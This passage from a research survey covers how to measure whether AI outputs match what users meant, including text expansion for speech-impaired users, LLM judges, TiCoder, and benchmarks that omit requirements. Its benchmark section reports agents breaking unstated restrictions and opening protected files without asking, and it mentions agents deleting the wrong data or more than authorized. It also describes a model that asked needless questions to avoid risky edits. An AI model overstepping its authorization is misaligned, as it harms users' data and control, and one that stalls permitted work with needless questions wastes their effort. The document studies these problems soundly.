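These results are good evidence that context helps a model expand initials, but the 88% is probably too high. For the generated sentences, Gemini received the same object, emotion and reason for speaking that the other model had used to write the sentence. A real device would have to infer them, perhaps from a camera and an eye tracker. Lacosse and colleagues also don't report checking their judge against human ratings, and with a list of five, a lenient judge has five chances to accept a wrong expansion. If it had an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong expansion, it would count a list of five wrong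 ones as a success 23% of the time.

Like the earlier replays, the study stops when the list appears. If a user then rejected a misreading, the misreading would still count as misalignment under this definition, even though the conversation would contain no error of meaning.

### Asking the writer

A user's own rating is the most direct evidence, because only the user can compare the text with what they had in mind. Ratings can also be collected in daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who communicated almost every day through a device that decoded his attempted speech, and who rated its accuracy after each sentence. Each word appeared only after he had tried to say it, so he was comparing it with a word he had already chosen.

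Without a rating, researchers may not be able to work out what a user meant, even with the user's help. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the participant produced 1,189 sentences of his own. The researchers asked him what he had meant, studied the context and examined the decoded sounds, but could confirm the intended words for only 925 (78%). The other 264 may well contain more errors than the confirmed ones, since a badly garbled sentence is harder to reconstruct.

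Rating messages takes effort. If a SpeakFaster user had to press one more key to rate "I saw him play in the bedroom", the keystroke saving would fall from 76% to 72%. Rereading the sentence would also take time, and a tired user might start giving every message the same rating. Researchers could reduce the effort by asking users to rate only a random sample of messages. If a user rated 100 messages over several weeks and found five wrong, the true share of wrong messages would probably be between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to distinguish Team A from Team B.

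Reviewing logs later avoids interrupting the conversation but relies on memory. Someone who reads "I like pop music" a month afterwards may not remember that they originally meant "punk". Reviewing messages the same evening, with the other person's remarks beside them, should help. Some messages will also be missing from the logs. The man with the brain-computer interface could switch on a privacy mode, and the researchers could not analyse anything he said while it was on. His most personal messages, where exact wording may matter most, are probably the least likely to be in the log.

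As with the essays written with an AI assistant, a user who changed their mind after reading a suggestion may rate the message highly. Someone who overlooked a missing word when accepting a sentence may overlook it again when rating the message.

### Recording the intention first

Researchers can reduce these problems by recording what the writer intends to say before the device suggests anything. Frisch and colleagues note that laboratory studies often give participants a goal. For example, a participant might have to tell a doctor that they want to postpone an operation until after a family wedding. Unlike in a copying task, participants choose their own words, and the researchers can still check whether the message conveys the delay. However, because the researchers chose the goal, participants may care less about getting the message exactly right.

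To study people's own messages, a device could occasionally hold back its suggestions until the user has noted what they mean by entering a few keywords or choosing a picture. The user would then see this note beside the finished message. If they prefer the note, the message contains an error, and if they prefer the message, they have changed their mind, possibly because of the suggestion. At 2 words per minute, two keywords take a minute, so this would be practical only for a small sample. Writing the note could also make people check more carefully than usual, which would raise the catch rate.

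Some systems already record part of what the user means to say. In SpeakFaster, the user types the first letter of each word, so "I don't want the operation yet" becomes "idwtoy", and a candidate that drops "yet" doesn't match. This prevents only some errors, because the system can still substitute one word for another with the same first letter, such as "punk" and "pop".

### Whether the message worked

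Researchers can also look at what the listener did. For example, a study could show only the user which of four pictures is the right one and have the listener pick it from the user's messages. The user can choose any wording, and the two can clear up misunderstandings as they would in ordinary conversation. If the researchers time the whole exchange, the total includes the minutes the user spends correcting a quick but wrong sentence.

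One in four of the listener's guesses would be right by chance, so the results need to allow for that. Task success is also a coarse measure. A customer may get the right book after sending a message that sounded rude, and a joke or a condolence has no obvious task to complete. A model might also complete a predictable request without the user's input, which is the authorship problem again.

### One missing word

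Suppose a patient means "I don't want the operation yet" but accepts and speaks a suggestion that leaves out "yet". The first two results in this table follow from the definitions. The others are expected from the evidence above and from how each measure works.

| Measure | Likely result | Does it detect the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No match | Yes, but it would reject any paraphrase too |
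| Word error rate | 1 word in 6, or 17% | Only as a small error |
| Embedding similarity | Above 0.8 | Probably not |
| Two-way entailment | Uncertain | Perhaps |
| LLM judge with the clinical prompt | 1 (minor impact) | Probably, but it may underrate it |
| User's rating straight afterwards | Low if the user notices | Only if the user notices |
| User's later review of the log | Depends on memory and context | Perhaps |
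| Comparison with an intention recorded first | Mismatch | Yes, if the record mentions the delay |
| Task success: refuse surgery this week | Success | No |
| Task success: postpone the surgery | Probable failure | Yes, unless the listener asks |

Word error rate would penalize a good paraphrase far more. "I'd rather wait before having the operation" keeps the patient's meaning but has a word error rate of 100%.

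*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has the closest published example for embedding similarity. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the pair that disagreed scored higher. Cosine similarity is also the same whether a "yet" is removed or added, but the consequences differ. A patient whose "yet" is removed may drop off the waiting list, while one who meant a firm refusal and has a "yet" added may have to keep refusing.

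Both sentences state that the patient doesn't want the operation now, but "yet" hints that this may change. Entailment is uncertain because a model could reasonably treat that hint as part of the meaning or ignore it.

An LLM judge is likely to detect the missing word, but its verdict depends on its instructions. Ellis and colleagues' prompt lists an omitted answer about future surgery on the other eye as an example of minor impact, because the omission doesn't affect treatment of the current condition. That rating is sensible for a follow-up call after a cataract operation, but it would be a poor guide if the surgeon were waiting to hear whether to cancel this patient's operation or choose a later date. The judge would therefore need to be told what decision depended on the answer.

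## Measuring whether generated code does what the user meant

A computer can run a program and compare its behaviour with a specification, which it cannot do with a sentence. It is harder to make sure that the specification matches what the user wants. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating an informal request into checkable specifications, and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. They might want one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that appeared once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Tests for either version are easy to write, but they can't show which version the user wants.

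### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri proposes judging a specification by whether it accepts correct behaviour (soundness) and rejects wrong behaviour (completeness). Researchers can't try every input, so they estimate both from examples with known correct results. They measure soundness by checking that the specification accepts each correct result, and completeness by altering the results or the program itself and counting how many altered versions the specification rejects.

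Suppose a user asks for a function to "delete records older than 30 days", and a language model proposes the specification "no remaining record is more than 30 days old". The user confirms that if the records are 29, 30 and 31 days old, the first two should remain. A researcher then alters this result in four ways and also tries a stricter specification, which adds that every record aged 30 days or less must remain:

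| Records that remain | First specification | Stricter specification |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 30 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 29, 30 and 31 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 29 only | Accepts | Rejects |
| 30 only | Accepts | Rejects |
| None | Accepts | Rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this example. The first rejects only one of the four altered results, so its completeness is 25%, and a function that deleted every record would satisfy it. The second is stricter and rejects all four, so its completeness is 100%, but it would score lower if one of the alterations had only added a made-up record, because it would accept that result.

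Lahiri describes a real case of the same mistake. A language model wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that an always-true condition gets a perfect soundness score because it never rejects a correct result. Measured completeness depends on which alterations are chosen. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses programs with deliberate bugs and describes its score as a proxy. Lahiri adds that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI actually make. A specification that catches a leftover record from last year may still miss an error on day 30.

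Both estimates also rely on results that the user has confirmed, so someone has to ask the user which results are correct. If this user had wanted records deleted on day 30, only the 29-day-old record should remain, and the stricter specification would be unsound.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, looks for the cases most worth asking about. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

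1. The user describes a function in plain English.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the result in that test is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined (meaning that the function doesn't need to handle that input). In one version, the user can also enter the right result.
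6. TiCoder discards the candidates that disagree with a yes or no.
7. After a few rounds, the user receives the remaining candidates and the approved tests.

To measure how evenly a test divides the candidates, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. For the request to delete old records, suppose that six of ten candidates keep a record aged exactly 30 days and four delete it:

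| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record 10 days old remains | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A record 45 days old is gone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A record exactly 30 days old remains | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

TiCoder shows the user the third test to approve or reject. If the user reads "older than 30 days" literally, they approve it, and TiCoder discards the four candidates that delete the record. If the user's privacy policy requires deletion on day 30, they reject it, and TiCoder discards the other six. Either answer settles the question without the user having to read any code.

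### Evidence from users and simulations

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five AI suggestions, and the programmer had to find the one that was correct. The control assistant showed all five. With the other two assistants, the programmer first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant discarded any suggestions inconsistent with the answers.

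| | No questions | Yes or no | User enters the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The other difference in correctness and the differences in time could be due to chance.

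These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose tests that would catch one or two of the faulty suggestions in each task. They also told the programmers what the function should do, so the study shows that the questions help people recognize code that matches a known intention, but not whether the questions help people who haven't decided what they want.

If the user gives a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct candidate. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone agreed when the assistant proposed 0 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, but half wrongly entered 3 when they had to enter the result themselves. The proposed answer evidently helped, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if it had been wrong.

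They also ran TiCoder on two sets of programming problems, using the reference solution in place of a user to answer its questions. On one set, the share of problems for which GPT-4's first suggestion was correct rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. The abstract gives an average improvement of about 46 percentage points when the simulated user can also correct the result, but the paper's detailed results average about 33. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that, in simulations, an earlier version took an average of 1.5 to 1.7 questions to find a test that matched the user's intent. Real users sometimes answer wrongly, so these results are upper limits.

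TiCoder's main weakness is that it depends on differences between the candidates. Suppose all ten count a record's age from its creation date, but the user meant the date of its last edit. A record created 40 days ago and edited yesterday disappears in every version, so a test of that case scores 0 and TiCoder has no basis for asking the user about it.

Shared misreadings of this kind may be common. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) removed requirements from 49 short programming problems and had two models write five solutions to each. Over 92% of the solutions passed the test of the remaining requirements. On average per problem, 54.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke a removed requirement. For more than 90% of the problems, either all of a model's passing solutions broke a removed requirement or none did.

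The violation rates reflect how much the researchers removed. In one problem, a function that swaps upper and lower case also had to reverse any text without letters, which hardly anyone would guess. The agreement among solutions is still a concern for TiCoder, although more candidates, or candidates from different models, might disagree more often. Lahiri notes that generating many candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

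### Benchmarks that leave out requirements

Researchers also test whether an agent notices on its own that requirements are missing. They remove requirements from a task, give the agent a way to ask about them, and test the finished code against the full set.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client who knows all the requirements, then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, passed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start.

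Asking questions clearly helps, but not all of the gain comes from avoiding errors of meaning. Some of the missing details concerned how to start the program and what form its output should take. An agent that didn't ask could get these details wrong and fail even if it understood the client's purpose, as with the overly strict tests in SWE-bench. The simulated client also knows every answer, but real clients often don't.

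In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked the agents to explain the requirements, to distinguish misunderstanding from poor programming. Code passed the matching tests 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, when the agent explained the requirement correctly, and 34–68% of the time when the explanation was wrong. Some agents got a requirement wrong even after the client had fully explained it.

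The researchers also checked their tests for soundness and completeness. For every program, the tests accepted two correct versions and rejected one deliberately wrong version. Each wrong version broke only one requirement, and the tasks have about five each, so this check did not cover most requirements.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) score the questions themselves. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps, many of which become apparent only once the agent starts work. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. The researchers combine them as follows:

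Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. But under this formula, an agent could repeat a relevant question in different words without lowering its precision.

With full information, the four models tested, all from early 2026, solved 67–85% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, none solved more than 10%, and overlooking a single gap was enough to fail a task. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding relevant questions and penalizing irrelevant or repeated ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

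*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes details from 419 programming problems, including whether a range includes its endpoints, the same ambiguity as in the record on day 30. The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions each, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 per problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many were about the wrong things. One of the benchmark's scores rewards asking the important questions early. An agent that asks one of three important questions and then stops gets full marks on that score, so the benchmark also scores whether the number of rounds was appropriate.

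Agents seem least likely to ask about restrictions that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks with different kinds of information missing. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and nearly always respected the restrictions. When the researchers left the restrictions out, agents completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke at least one restriction. This is partly a result of the design, since an agent can't follow a rule it has never seen. But agents could have asked before opening protected files, and they seldom did. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised the share of runs completed without breaking a restriction from zero to only about 3%.

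For requests that change or delete data, the kind of mistake also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes acting on the wrong target from doing more than the user authorized. An agent told to delete old customer records might delete old invoices instead, or delete the right records along with their backups. The benchmark also separates asking for clarification from refusing, because asking moves the task forward even though both leave it unfinished.

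### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user a question saves time on average if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the time needed to fix a wrong guess, is greater than the time needed to answer. If answering takes 30 seconds and restoring deleted records takes an hour, asking saves time when the chance of a wrong guess is above about 0.8%. If the mistake would take a minute to fix, that chance must be above 50%.

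Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking needless questions, which use up the user's patience. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that a good question must affect the result and be one the user can answer. A small model trained on these principles matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that drafts many questions and, before asking any, checks whether the answers would change the program's behaviour.

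Counting questions gives a quick, necessary question the same weight as a long, pointless one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) instead scores user effort, giving each question one point, up to one more if it is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have found the answer itself. In simulated customer service, limiting agents to between one and three questions lowered the effort score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task score. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. It is unknown whether the reduction in effort would be similar in programming.

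Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people AI advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three AI answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one.

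| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the difference probably came from better personalization. The assistant that asked questions followed people's preferences, while the other one guessed them at random, so its users had more reasons to request changes. But people who answered questions identified 23% of the errors in the parts of the decision that the questions covered and 37% of the errors elsewhere. Answering questions about a part seems to have given people unwarranted confidence in it.

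If these acceptance rates held elsewhere, an assistant's questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of its errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising (39/52 = 0.75). The questions in SWE-Clar cut GPT-5.6 Luna's failures by almost half, from 94% to 51%, so asking may well be worthwhile even if users then check less.

### Auditing accepted code

None of these methods measures how much of the code that people accept in ordinary work is wrong. For that, a company can audit a random sample:

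1. Someone outside the team draws the sample from everything that users accepted in a given period, whether or not it is still in the code.
2. They remove any sign of who or what wrote each item and mix in some code written by people.
3. Reviewers read the request and its context, run the code on borderline cases, and mark it right, wrong or undecided.
4. For undecided items, they ask the person who made the request about a specific case, such as "This deletes records on day 30. Did you want that?"

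Hiding the source keeps reviewers from judging AI code more harshly or more leniently, although they may still recognize its style. The fourth step is necessary because reviewers often can't tell what the requester wanted, as with the 51 undecided patches in the study of SWE-bench. If 8 of 100 items are wrong and 20 remain undecided, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

If 8 of 100 items are wrong and none are undecided, the 95% confidence interval for the wrong-acceptance share is about 4% to 15%, which is too wide to detect a small improvement. With 32 wrong out of 400, the interval narrows to about 6% to 11%. Reliably detecting a fall from 8% to 6% would take about 2,500 items from each version of the assistant. At 20 minutes per item, reviewing 100 items takes about 33 hours.

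A random sample can miss rare errors. If one accepted change in 100 deletes something it shouldn't, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Companies should therefore review a larger share of risky changes, such as deletions, and report those results separately.

### Planted errors

An audit of accepted code doesn't show how many errors users caught before accepting it. Suppose users accept half of an assistant's suggestions and 8% of the accepted ones are wrong, so 4 of every 100 suggestions are accepted errors. The assistant might be wrong 20% of the time, with users catching 80% of its errors, or wrong 5% of the time, with users catching only 20%. The first case calls for a better assistant, and the second for making checking easier.

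If the company plants errors to find the catch rate, it can combine that with the audit result and work out how often the assistant is wrong:

share of suggestions that are wrong = acceptance rate × wrong-acceptance share / (1 − catch rate)

With a catch rate of 60%, this gives 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.4, or 10%.

The catch rate for planted errors is informative only to the extent that they resemble real ones. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, each of 21 people saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the contradiction. Planting errors in real work is risky, so the software should reveal each one as soon as the user accepts it, before the code can run on real data. Users who know about the planted errors may check more carefully than usual, which would inflate the catch rate.

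### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it detects | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Specifications that reject right results or accept wrong ones | Examples that the user has confirmed | Use only alterations that are easy to reject |
| TiCoder's questions | Differences between candidate programs | Several candidates and a few answers from the user | Generate candidates that all behave alike, so there is nothing to ask |
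| Benchmarks with missing requirements | Whether an agent notices gaps and asks about them | Building tasks and simulating a user | Train on the kinds of gap the benchmark contains |
| User-attention cost | Questions that are unnecessary or hard to read | A judge checked against people's ratings | Word questions to please the judge |
| Random audit | The wrong-acceptance share in ordinary work | Reviewers' and requesters' time | Choose lenient reviewers or leave out difficult items |
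| Planted errors | The catch rate | Users' time and the risk of a planted error escaping | Plant errors that are easy to spot |
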